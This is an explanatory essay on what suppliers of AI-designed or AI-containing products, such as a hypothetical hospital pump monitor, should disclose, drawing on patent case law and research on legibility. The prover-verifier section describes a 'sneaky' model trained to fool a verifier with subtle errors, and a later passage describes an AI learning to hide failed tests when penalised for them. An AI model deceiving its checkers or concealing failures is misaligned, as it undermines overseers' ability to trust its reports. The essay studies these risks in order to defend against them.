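Once the pump bracket's design is finished, a workshop could print it even if the supplier deleted the AI program that shaped it. Some products, however, contain a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than written instructions. Suppose the supplier adds a monitor to the hospital's oxygen pump that senses the bracket's vibration and sounds an alarm if the metal starts to crack. A drawing of the monitor's case and circuits would not show when the alarm will sound.

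A simple formula for a trained model is y = f(x, θ). For the monitor, x is a recording of the vibration and y is a score for how likely the bracket is to be cracked. The architecture, f, is the general form of the calculation, and θ stands for the weights, a long list of numbers used in it. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error on n examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

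where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. A supplier who discloses only the architecture has provided a recipe with the quantities missing. Anyone who wants to reproduce the monitor needs either the weights or enough information about the training to produce good weights of their own.

The formula also shows why a reviewer should care about the training examples. If all the recordings came from pumps running at 25 hertz, two sets of weights could have the same average error but behave quite differently at 40 hertz, and the training would not favour the better one.

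### Blood pressure, furnace linings and waste

The appeal boards of the European Patent Office have decided several cases about inventions that contain a trained model. One of these, *T 0161/18* (2020), concerned a method for calculating how much blood the heart pumps. The method used a neural network, a common type of trained model, to convert a blood pressure curve measured elsewhere in the body into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart.

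The application disclosed little about the training data, except that it should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The Board held that this was not enough. The application did not identify suitable input data or include even one suitable dataset, so a skilled person could not repeat the training.

The applicant also argued that the network made the result more precise by accounting for resonance in the arteries. The Board did not accept this argument because the application did not explain how the training would achieve it.

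This decision is a weak precedent because the Board raised the disclosure objection itself, the applicant did not respond to it, and the reasoning is one paragraph long. It still attracted attention. Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, thought it was the first time an EPO board had rejected an AI application for this reason.

In 2018 the five largest patent offices said that applicants could meet the disclosure rules by, for example, explaining how they trained the model and providing the data. Hagel notes that giving the public access to the data is usually impractical, and that applicants want to keep it confidential. He suggests that applicants could instead explain how to select and process suitable data. Applicants for software patents once included their source code, but later they only had to describe the program in enough detail for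 a programmer to write the code.

This would probably let a competent engineer train a similar monitor. It would be less useful to someone checking the supplier's own monitor, whose mistakes depend on the recordings the supplier used.

The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024) examined training data in much more detail. Steelworks hold molten metal in vessels with a heat-resistant lining, which gradually wears away. The patent claimed a method of collecting data about the lining, the metal and the process, building a model from them and using it to calculate the wear. The patent named broad categories of data, such as "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters," but not which measurements to use. If a temperature changed during the process, a reader would not know whether to record the first value, the last or the average.

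The patent's owner replied that machine learning makes such details unnecessary. It argued that training finds the relationships in the data and reduces the influence of irrelevant measurements, so nobody has to understand what causes the wear. A steelworks could therefore choose some sensible measurements and train the model on data from its ordinary operations.

The Board had two good answers. First, ignoring irrelevant measurements does not help if an important one is missing, and without a worked example nobody could tell whether the patent had covered the important ones. Second, ordinary operations may produce poor training data, because steelworks try to keep conditions constant. A model trained on tiny fluctuations might learn coincidental patterns, and it could not predict the effect of changing anything that had stayed constant in the data.

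The Board objected that the patent disclosed only the general idea of connecting inputs to outputs through a "black box", on the assumption that this would work. It did not require the owner to explain what causes wear.

Data from the hospital could be just as uninformative as data from the steelworks. A pump that runs at 25 hertz all year might produce a million nearly identical recordings that would be less useful than a few hundred at different speeds. The Board said training data must cover at least the conditions relevant to the intended use. A deployment rule should require at least this, and permit use outside those conditions only if the supplier has tested the model there.

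### A patent on estimating waste from pictures

The most recent of the three decisions, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0048/24* (2025), concerned a device for estimating what is in a pit of waste. An incineration plant could use the estimate to control the crane or the fire. One part of the device generated training data associated with images of waste, and another used the data to train a model. A third part put "data of" a new image into the model and obtained "a value representing composition of the waste."

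The Board found that the claim left four things open:

- The input could be a raw image, features extracted from it or an average property such as its colour tone.
- The output could be how flammable the waste was, its density or its water content, or whether it contained something that should not go into the incinerator.
- The accuracy could range from sorting waste into three classes about as reliably as a person does to rating its flammability in steps of 1%.
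- The model could be almost any kind. The patent listed very different techniques and gave the formula y = f(x, θ), which fits virtually all of them.

The patent included no specific examples. In October 2025, about five weeks before the hearing, the owner submitted one with sample images, statistics on the training data, details of the algorithm and measurements of its accuracy.

The Board accepted that this example showed one way to make the invention work. But the patent did not include the details, and skilled people did not already know all of them. The Board did not need to decide whether the example had arrived too late. Under the whole-range rule applied in T 0149/21, one example would be enough only if readers could use it to carry out everything claimed. Readers could not learn from a system that sorts waste into three classes how to reach 1% accuracy or measure something else.

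A safety reviewer could have used the owner's example no matter when it was submitted. Although the example could not save the patent, it might have justified permission to sort waste into three classes at plants like the one in the pictures.

The Board thought readers would need a "comprehensive research programme" to explore the possibilities. For example, five kinds of input, six outputs, three levels of accuracy and ten types of model would make 900 combinations, and trying them all at a week each would take about 17 years. The burden was undue because the patent gave readers no guidance on where to start. The Board stressed that neither the breadth of the claim nor the work needed for each attempt was decisive by itself.

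The company opposing the patent asked the Board to apply criteria from the two earlier decisions. The Board refused, saying there were "no special requirements and no general rules" for machine learning. It said that one detail can make up for the lack of another. For instance, if a patent clearly defines the inputs and outputs, a skilled person may be able to work out a suitable kind of model.

A patent can sensibly leave out details that a skilled person could work out, because it only has to enable that person to build something that works. This approach is less suitable for deciding whether to permit the use of a particular model. An engineer may be able to work out which network would suit a pump monitor, but not which network the supplier installed. A deployment rule therefore needs a fixed list of details to disclose, even if patent law does not.

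### What passed and failed in the United States

The USPTO's appeal board has also decided cases about machine learning, although its decisions do not bind the Federal Circuit. The law firm Sterne Kessler compared three of these decisions in March 2026.

In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), Facebook wanted to patent a method for finding more people to show an advertisement to. The method trained a model on the users an advertiser had targeted, then used it to score how well other users fitted that group. The examiner thought the application offered little more than a statement that machine learning could do this. The board disagreed, because the application specified the training inputs and the desired output, and explained how to use the model. A skilled person could choose a neural network or a simpler method, and already knew how to train either.

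*Ex parte Allen* (2021) concerned an IBM system that combined a patient's medication records and decided whether to remove a drug from the list. Some of the claims relied on scores, but IBM did not explain in its application how to calculate them. It wrote only that an expert might choose the weights for combining the scores, or that machine learning might find those weights. The board found this insufficient. A programmer might have been able to devise a scoring method, but the written description test required IBM to show that it already had one.

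Both applications had other problems, according to Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*. The disclosure objection in *Allen* affected only some of the narrower claims. Facebook's claims met the disclosure requirement, but the board still rejected them as an abstract idea, partly because Facebook had not explained in the application how its model differed from known ones.

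*Ex parte Lev* (2024) concerned a way to detect unusual data with a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. One produces imitations of real data and the other tries to detect them. The examiner listed 18 details that the application had left out. Sterne Kessler names six:

- the loss functions, which are the formulas for the error that training tries to reduce
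- pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language
- the parameters, weights or coefficients
- the layout of the network
- the unlabelled data
- an analysis of whether training settles down and remains stable.

The applicants argued that they had to explain only their new way of manipulating the data, because such networks were already well known. Google Scholar listed more than 10,000 results about them. The board agreed that the field was mature and its practitioners highly skilled. It still found that the application did not enable the invention, because the application gave no working example and described the task as "extremely complex."

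Sterne Kessler suggests that the 18 items work as a checklist, but a later decision, *Ex parte Husain* (January 2026), shows that applicants do not always have to complete it. The second part of Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements* describes the case, which concerned a model that produces sonar images for underwater vehicles. The board accepted a disclosure that specified no particular architecture and gave no working example, but spent more than 35 paragraphs on how to build and train suitable models.

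The applicants in *Kirti* and *Husain* explained how to train a model for the task and relied on general knowledge for the rest. The applicants in *Allen* and *Lev* left out details of the part that was new or difficult. General knowledge of how to train neural networks is not enough for a reader to make a particular one work on a hard problem.

The board was also lenient in *Husain* because the claim did not specify any particular level of performance. The monitor's supplier has to promise one, because a hospital has no use for an alarm that might miss most cracks. A reviewer should therefore ask for details like those missing in *Lev*, even if a patent application for the monitor could omit some of them.

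Europe seems to require more disclosure than the United States. In *Examining U.S. and Europe Patent Disclosure for AI Inventions* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Distefano and colleagues found three applications that the EPO's boards refused for insufficient disclosure although the USPTO had granted the American versions. In another European case, about predicting which rehabilitation would suit a patient, the board complained that the application did not give the minimum number of patients needed for training, and called the disclosure "more like an invitation to a research program." Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that European applicants do not have to provide the dataset, but must describe it well enough for others to reproduce the training.

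### Depositing a model like a microbe

Patent law has already dealt with inventions that words cannot fully describe. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), an American appeals court considered two antibiotics made by a newly discovered bacterium. The inventors could describe how the bacterium looked and grew, but nobody could reliably find the same strain in nature from a description. So before applying for the patent, they deposited a sample in a government collection, on terms that would give the public access once the patent was granted. The Patent Office objected that the public could not obtain the bacterium on the filing date, but the court held that the disclosure was adequate.

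Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an inventor can deposit one sample with a recognised institution, and every member country must accept the deposit. The institution checks that the sample is alive and stores it for at least 30 years.

Deposits can help with written description as well as enablement. In *Enzo Biochem v. Gen-Probe* (2002), the patent's owner had deposited pieces of DNA without giving their sequences. The Federal Circuit held that referring to the deposit could adequately describe the DNA. But a deposit covers only what is in it. The inventors in *Wands* had deposited one of their cell lines, and this did not settle whether readers could obtain the other antibodies they claimed.

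Legal scholars including Tabrez Ebrahim, Alfred Früh and Mateo Aboy have discussed extending deposits to the data or models behind AI inventions. A model is in some ways easier to deposit than a bacterium, because it does not have to be kept alive and every copy is identical. If the pump monitor had 200,000 weights and each took four bytes, they would fill less than a megabyte. The depositary could check the file by running the model on a few recordings and comparing the outputs with the supplier's. It would also need to keep the software that runs the model, since the weights might be useless without it in 30 years.

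A small model's size is therefore a poor reason not to deposit it. Even a trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, although running such a model takes much more expensive equipment. Training data can be far larger, and the supplier may not have the right to copy it.

Privacy is a better objection. The blood pressure network would have needed records from many patients, who might not want those records in a public collection. Removing names may not be enough if other details could identify the patients. Even depositing only the weights carries some risk, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

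Suppliers also have reason to worry that disclosure would let others copy their models. Working out how to make an antibiotic from a bacterium still takes some effort, but anyone with the monitor's weights and software could copy the monitor immediately. A patent might protect the supplier from copying in some countries, but permission to use the monitor would not. Giving access only to reviewers would reduce the risk.

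Random variation in training matters most in deciding what to deposit. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so, as Sterne Kessler notes, the same code and data can produce different models. Suppose the supplier trains the monitor twice and tests both versions on 1,000 recordings, of which 20 come from cracked brackets. The first version never sounds the alarm, while the second detects all 20 cracks but also gives 20 false alarms. Both are right 98% of the time, but they disagree about 40 recordings, and only the second is useful to the hospital.

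This example is extreme, but it shows why the supplier should deposit the weights as well as the data and training code. With only the data and code, a reviewer who followed the instructions perfectly might still test a different monitor from the one on the pump. The supplier should also treat every retrained version as a new design that needs its own tests.

The deposit would let a reviewer reproduce the monitor exactly, but it would not explain why the monitor works. Someone with a sample of the bacterium in *Argoudelis* could grow it and make the antibiotics without knowing how the bacterium produced them. The monitor's 200,000 weights would fill 400 pages at 500 to a page, and an engineer who read them all would probably learn nothing about when the alarm will fail. The engineer could learn more by experimenting with the copy, such as by playing it recordings at 40 hertz or switching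 off parts of the network.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A supplier that refuses to hand over its model might instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Bonadio and colleagues reviewed this method, among other ideas, for patent applicants.

For the monitor, the proof could work like this:

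1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that it could not in practice match with any other weights.
2. The reviewer chooses 1,000 recordings that the supplier has not seen and sends them to the supplier.
3. The supplier runs the monitor and returns its answers, with a proof that they came from the weights that match the fingerprint.
4. The reviewer checks the proof and compares the answers with the correct ones.

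The supplier could not secretly use a better model for the test or change the weights after seeing the recordings. If the hospital could also check the fingerprint of the installed monitor, it would know that it had received the version that passed. The main drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model.

But the proof would not show the reviewer whether the recordings were a fair test. If they all came from heated wards, the proof would still be valid but would reveal nothing about how the monitor behaves on a cold roof. A supplier could also prove 98% accuracy for a monitor whose alarm never sounds, so the reviewer needs to see the individual answers.

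A zero-knowledge proof would be a poor form of disclosure for a patent, because it would give the public nothing they could use to make the invention when the patent expired. It is more useful for a safety review, where the supplier may have a legitimate reason to keep the weights secret. Even then, letting the reviewer test a sealed copy of the model might provide similar evidence with less effort, and would make it easier to try new recordings when a result looked odd.

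### What should come with the monitor

The list below is for products that contain a trained model. It would apply to the bracket only if the supplier wanted advance permission for any brackets its program might design in future. The details of the monitor are invented.

| What the supplier should provide | Example for the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model, or secure access to one | The weights, the software that runs them, a fingerprint, and ten recordings with the monitor's answers |
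| The inputs and outputs | One-second recordings from a sensor at the foot of the rib; the alarm sounds when the score exceeds 0.7 |
| The source and range of the training data | 5,000 indoor recordings of 12 brackets at 10 to 25 hertz; an engineer cut cracks in two of the brackets with a saw |
| The training method | The network's layout, the loss function and the settings; five training runs, and the reason for choosing the fourth |
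| Test results, including each type of error | The alarm sounded for 17 of 20 cracked brackets and 17 of 980 sound ones; nobody tested it outdoors |
| What anyone knows about why it works | The engineers think it detects a fall in the bracket's natural frequency, but have not checked |

If the data is too private or too large to provide in full, the supplier could describe it instead, but the reviewer should be able to inspect a sample. If the supplier leaves out anything else, it should have to explain why the reviewer does not need it.

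With this file, a reviewer could see that the monitor has not been shown to work outdoors or above 25 hertz. They should also worry that the monitor may have learned to recognise saw cuts. A saw cut leaves a gap, whereas the two sides of a crack caused by vibration can press together and rub, so the two may sound different. If the 20 cracked brackets in the test had saw cuts too, the good result would not reveal this problem, and neither would a deposit or a zero-knowledge proof. The reviewer should ask the supplier to test the monitor on brackets that cracked on a vibration rig before anyone relies on it in a hospital.

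## Whether expert readers can tell a true account from a false one

A supplier could send the hospital a complete recipe for the pump bracket, a clear explanation of its curved rib and an engineer to answer questions about both, and the explanation could still be wrong. The engineer may sincerely believe that the rib stops the bracket from shaking, when a thick section at the base prevents most of the shaking. Disclosure protects the hospital from this mistake only if someone reading the file can spot it.

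Patent offices have little practice at spotting such mistakes, because they do not normally test inventions. Joseph Newman's surplus-energy machine went to a government laboratory only after a court order. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) describes how a team led by Hwang Woo-suk reported in *Science* in 2005 that it had cloned human embryos. The team had faked the data and the journal retracted the report, but Hwang still received a US patent on the technique in 2014.

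### Experiments nobody carried out

Patents can legally contain invented results. One granted US patent describes a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. The man does not exist, and according to Freilich, real experiments have found the extract extremely toxic. The patent office allows this account, known as a prophetic example, because the applicant wrote it in the present tense.

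The practice grew out of mechanical patents, which inventors could get for machines they had drawn but never built. Chemists then asked for the same treatment, with a described experiment instead of a drawing, although chemical results are much harder to predict. In 1981 the Patent Office told applicants to make clear which experiments were real, because examiners had "little or no resources to test the veracity of representations made by applicants." It withdrew most of this guidance nine months later but kept the rule about tenses.

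Freilich used that rule to count prophetic examples, with a computer program that sorted 12.3 million examples by verb tense. The examples came from 2.2 million chemistry and biology patents and applications published between 1976 and 2017. At least 17% of the examples in granted patents were prophetic. Of the patents that had examples, 24% mixed prophetic and real ones and another 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent who checked 100 of the program's decisions found nine mistakes. In six of them, the program had classified a prophetic example as real, so the true share of prophetic examples may be slightly higher.

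The count still depends on applicants using the right tense. In *Science Fiction*, Freilich and Ouellette (2019) reproduce a present-tense recipe that ends with 1.8 grams of a compound melting at 183 to 184 °C. They take the tense as a sign that probably nobody had made the compound. But the melting point is strangely exact for a guess. Somebody may have written up a real experiment in the wrong tense, and a reader of the patent has no way to find out.

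Scientists seem to almost always miss the distinction between hypothetical and actual experiments in patents. Freilich looked at how a scientific publication had cited each of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples. In 99 cases the citation did not make clear that the experiment was hypothetical. Some of those scientists may have known and not mentioned it, but their readers would still have been misinformed. The one author who made clear that the experiment was hypothetical was named as an inventor on 34 patents and applications.

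Examiners did no better. Freilich read the files of another 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and that an examiner had at some point rejected for lack of enablement or usefulness. None of the files discussed the fact that the experiments were imaginary.

Freilich did not repeat any experiments, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. There are some reasons to doubt them. In a sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, 41% gave detailed results, which are harder to predict than general ones. Owners were also more likely to abandon patents with more prophetic examples, perhaps because the experiments failed when they tried them, though they abandon patents for many other reasons.

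Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 of the professionals who write these patents. Those who used prophetic examples said the examples helped protect variants that an inventor had no time or money to test, but agreed that clearly labelled predictions would protect them just as well. Several also suggested that the examples could impress investors, who might not realise they were fictional. Freilich and Ouellette reasonably conclude that this benefit is not worth keeping, and propose putting such examples under a heading such as "hypothetical experiment."

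A label would also help the bracket's reviewer, but only if the supplier is honest. A deployment rule should therefore also require the date, instrument and raw measurements for every result the supplier presents as real. An AI system could invent these too, so the reviewer should sometimes ask to see the broken bracket.

### Convincing specifications for things that do not work

AI systems make it much easier to write a convincing false account. In *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025) tested whether AI tools could write specifications that a patent examiner would be unlikely to reject. The team was a law professor (Lisa Ouellette), a former patent examiner (Victoria Fang) and an engineering professor (Nicholas Ouellette), so they could consider both what an examiner would accept and whether the engineering was right.

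The researchers used two AI patent-drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, and the general-purpose ChatGPT-4o. They gave the tools four technologies in fluid dynamics, the study of how liquids and gases move. Two already existed and were well documented, so they were probably in the tools' training data. The other two were hypothetical and required solutions to unsolved problems.

The tools generally described the existing technologies in enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, although they included some inaccurate or misleading statements. For the hypothetical technologies, no tool produced a workable solution. The specifications looked credible but were speculative or wrong, and they did not disclose the lack of a workable solution. According to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Fang thought the specifications for both kinds of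 technology would often have satisfied examiners at their current level of scrutiny.

The study was small, with at most a dozen combinations of tool and technology, all from one field. Fang's remark about examiners is an informed judgement, not a count of their decisions. The tools are also old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes about existing technologies and might solve some of the hypothetical problems. But the study's main warning is about readers, and it still applies to better models, because a model that writes better can also write a better explanation of something that does not work.

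Such a document can harm the researchers who later work out how to make the invention. If the office grants the patent, its owner can obstruct them. If the office refuses the patent, or nobody applies for one, an examiner may still treat the published text as proof that the invention is old and reject their application.

The USPTO requires people to review submissions that they draft with AI, but Ouellette and colleagues think this is not enough. They would require inventors to make at least one version of the invention before applying, or meet a stricter disclosure standard. They also want better training for examiners, with examples of inadequate disclosures, help from outside experts, and a longer period for challenging patents. The requirement to make the invention transfers best to AI-generated designs, because building even one bracket, for example, could show that the supplier's explanation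 is wrong.

They also suggest having AI systems flag doubtful disclosures for closer examination. *Pat-DEVAL* (Yoo and Pan, 2026) tests how closely such a system's judgments match those of experts. One language model wrote patent descriptions from 146 scientific papers, and another scored them. Three patent professionals scored the same descriptions. The correlation between the AI and human scores was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A common automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human scores.

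A correlation of 0.69 means that the AI scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48), which is good enough to decide which files to read first. But the AI judge could compare each description with the original paper, while someone reviewing a bracket design has no trustworthy original to compare it with. The judge would also have given a high score to a faithful description of a false paper.

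In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, the law professor Arti Rai argues that the problem is how little patent law requires. An invention's usefulness must be "credible," but in practice this rules out little more than inventions like perpetual motion machines. Stricter decisions such as *Amgen* help only with broad claims. An applicant who claims one specific molecule and only guesses at a use for it will probably meet the requirements as long as chemists can make the molecule. AI systems can now produce such guesses in enormous numbers.

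Rai would raise the standard for every application, whether a person or a machine had the idea. The USPTO set a precedent in 1999 when it announced that it would reject speculative applications on gene fragments, and the Federal Circuit upheld this approach in 2005.

A hospital needs to know whether the bracket works before hanging an oxygen pump on it, and the usual defence of a low standard doesn't address that need. The defence is that early patents help small companies raise money, and that experienced investors know to ignore the dubious ones. There is some evidence for the first claim.

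### What readers of patents report

Surveys of researchers give a more favourable picture of patents, though they also reveal doubts. Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012) and summarised the results in IPWatchdog (2013). She found that 64% had read patents, and 60% of those who read them for scientific information had found something useful. But only 38% of patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible.

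That last figure measures confidence, and readers can be confident in a recipe that is wrong. Ouellette and some former colleagues in nanotechnology therefore examined particular patents. They found useful information that was missing from scientific papers, but many of the patents left out details that they thought a researcher would need. Papers may have the same fault. One person in the survey trusted patents more, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps" from their papers.

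Later surveys confirm that many researchers read patents, but the share varies by field and country. According to Freilich, *Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017) found that 91% of scientists in industry and 78% of those in universities read them. *Patents, what are they good for?* (Resende Ferreira, Ricetto and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 42.8% of 421 chemistry researchers surveyed in Brazil consulted patents. Almost all of those who did said they had benefited, but respondents also criticised the technical details.

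These surveys are relevant to the dispute among legal scholars about how much patents teach. In *Patent Disclosure*, Jeanne Fromer treats teaching as central to the patent system. Later inventors built on the Wright brothers' work to create seaplanes and jets, and she argues that patent law encourages this kind of progress by making inventors share what they know.

Devlin (2010), in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, replies that many patents are too vague to teach much, especially in information technology, and cites Mark Lemley's work to show that inventors often ignore them. Inventors have reason to do so, because searching through patents is expensive and a company that knew about a patent it infringed may have to pay triple damages. In Devlin's view, people learn mostly from the products that patents encourage companies to make, so disclosure should give way when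 it conflicts with the incentive to invent. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, agrees that patents teach badly and likewise blames legalese and vague language.

The surveys are evidence against the claim that researchers ignore patents. Only three of Ouellette's 211 respondents seemed to avoid them for fear of damages, although people with that fear might not admit it. The complaint about quality is stronger, since even Ouellette's evidence supports it.

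It is also the only part of this dispute that matters for deployment. A reviewer has to read the file whether or not researchers generally read patents. Devlin's alternative, learning from the product, works for a paper clip but not for a bracket with a rib whose purpose nobody can tell by looking.

### Training a model to be easy to check

In patent surveys, readers report whether they trust a document. Experimenters can test readers' judgment more directly by giving them accounts already known to be right or wrong and counting how many they judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still one of the clearest measurements of legibility.

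The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct were reliable on solutions from before the training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. A bracket program that earns credit only for passing tests could drift in the same direction, since its score doesn't favour shapes that an engineer can follow.

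The researchers then trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to estimate whether a solution was correct. It practised on equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
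3. The researchers trained a fresh verifier with the new solutions added, and began another round.

The prover's reward depended on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V was above zero, the prover received V when the solution suited its role and −V when it did not. If V was zero or below, the prover received −1 either way. A helpful prover therefore lost 1 point for a correct solution that was less convincing than average, but only 0.3 for a wrong one that scored 0.3 above average. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, but training went less well.

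Over several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and the human judges checked them faster and made fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were right. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. It might translate one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation and do everything else correctly. The judges caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers thought might be flawed.

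Training for clarity made the model less accurate, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax." According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the model trained to be checkable got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. The researchers suspected that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This is another reason to be careful about checking a bracket with a model similar to the one that designed it.

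Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver was trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrote the solution so that a verifier could check it, and had to keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained in roughly the 2024 way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

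Separating the work of designing from the work of explaining suits AI-generated designs. The hospital needs to know how the bracket works, not how the program arrived at it, so a different system or a person can write the explanation afterwards. Nobody has to choose a worse bracket because it is easier to explain.

But Kim and Lee did not test their explanations on people. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. Because the translator almost always kept the solver's answer, about 43 of every 100 translations neatly presented a wrong answer. The training discouraged the translator from making wrong answers especially convincing, but only a trial with human readers could show whether this worked.

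Even the human results from 2024 are weak evidence about engineers. The judges had 45 seconds and a school problem with one right answer, whereas an engineer reviewing a bracket might have 40 hours and no answer key. More time should help, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

### When the expert is the one who is wrong

If an expert makes a mistake in an answer key, a grader who trusts the key will mark correct work as wrong. Similarly, most scientists long dismissed antibiotics for stomach ulcers because they were sure that acid was to blame.

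A reviewer could wrongly reject a good bracket in the same way. Suppose the reviewer calculates a natural frequency of 60 hertz and the supplier's AI-written file gives 80. The two should exchange calculations and find the step where they differ, and the reviewer should tap the bracket to hear which frequency is correct, instead of rejecting the file over the mismatch or giving in because the AI system is usually right.

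Such disagreements are easiest to settle when the question has one definite answer, like a frequency, or when a computer can check a formal proof. An explanation of what a rib does is less definite, so two engineers could argue about it for a long time before either thought of an experiment that would prove one of them wrong.

### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

Reviewers can miss real faults and see faults that aren't there, so anyone who relies on their decisions should find out how often they make each mistake. In 2013 Ouellette suggested a similar experiment for patents, in which programmers would be given fictitious software patents with different amounts of disclosure. The experiment would compare how long they took to write a working program and how good the program was. A regulator could adapt this by mixing test files in with the real ones. Some test files would describe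 sound brackets, and others would contain a deliberate fault. The example faults below are invented.

| Planted fault | How a reviewer could discover it |
|---|---|
| The supplier reports a vibration test that nobody carried out | Ask for the raw recording and the tested bracket |
| The formula for stiffness uses the square of the thickness instead of the cube | Predict the frequency of the 4 mm bracket with the 4 kg pump (55 hertz), then tap it (50 hertz) |
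| The explanation credits the curved rib with work that the base does | Simulate the bracket without the rib |
| Somebody has deleted the six brackets that cracked | Compare the number of brackets printed with the number of results |

People who plant faults may choose ones that are easy to find, so a regulator should also ask AI systems to write convincing explanations of bad brackets, much as the sneaky prover did. The supposedly sound files need checking too, preferably by testing real brackets, because otherwise a reviewer who finds a genuine error in one will look careless. The regulator has to remove every planted file before a hospital can act on it.

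Suppose that reviewers approve 30% of the faulty files and reject 20% of the sound ones. How far the hospital can trust an approval then depends on how many bad files suppliers submit. If f is the share of submitted files that are faulty, the share of approved files that are faulty is

0.3f / [0.3f + 0.8(1 − f)]

If reviewers' accuracy stays the same, raising the share of faulty submissions from 5% to 40% raises the share of approvals that are faulty from about 2% to 20%. If AI systems submit many plausible explanations of designs that do not work, approvals will therefore become less trustworthy unless reviewers improve.

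Measuring an error rate well takes many planted faults. A reviewer who misses three out of ten could have a true miss rate of about 7% to 65%. To be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than one fault in twenty, a regulator would need to see them catch 59 in a row. Few reviewers will handle that many test files, so the regulator would have to pool results across reviewers, and the average could hide a very poor one.

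### Penalties that teach silence

Planted faults test whether reviewers can spot errors, but reviewers also depend on suppliers to admit what went wrong. Punishing those admissions may make them rarer. If a regulator rejected every file that mentioned a failed test, fewer files would mention one, but the regulator could not tell from the files whether suppliers were making better brackets or had stopped reporting failures.

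An AI system that writes the files could go wrong in a similar way. If its developer penalised it during training whenever it mentioned a shortcut or a failed test, it could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them, without changing anything else it did.

Patent applicants may already be reacting to such an incentive. Rai examined drug patents on inventions probably made with AI and found that they disclose "virtually nothing about how AI was used." Rai suspects that applicants fear losing the patent if they mention AI, because an examiner might decide that no human invented the drug or that AI made it obvious. Rai proposes protecting applicants who report careful use of AI from both objections.

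A deployment rule could do something similar for suppliers. If the bracket's supplier admits that a cold test failed, the reviewer could order another test or exclude cold sites, without holding the admission against the rest of the file. But a hospital can't approve a bracket that cracks under its normal load just because the supplier admitted the flaw, so suppliers will always have a reason to hide the worst results.

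The rule therefore also has to make hiding them unprofitable. Suppose that admitting a result would cost the supplier €20,000 in extra tests, and that a reviewer has a 10% chance of discovering the result if the supplier leaves it out. A supplier that cares only about money will keep quiet unless the penalty for hiding the result is more than €200,000. If regular inspections of the test logs raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over €40,000 is enough.

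## The standard applied to three machine-generated designs

The pump bracket is a made-up example, and made-up examples tend to fit the rules, so three real designs are a fairer test: an electronic circuit from the 1990s, a set of microwave chips from 2024 and a collection of gravitational-wave detectors from 2025. For each one, a reviewer would ask whether a skilled person could reproduce it, what operating range the disclosure covers, whether anyone knows why it works, and whether an expert could approve it.

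### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a program designed by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

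An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. The program could use only 100 cells, in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, but the slower tone repeats only once a millisecond. The cells therefore had to measure an interval at least 200,000 times longer than their own delay, which many people thought was impossible.

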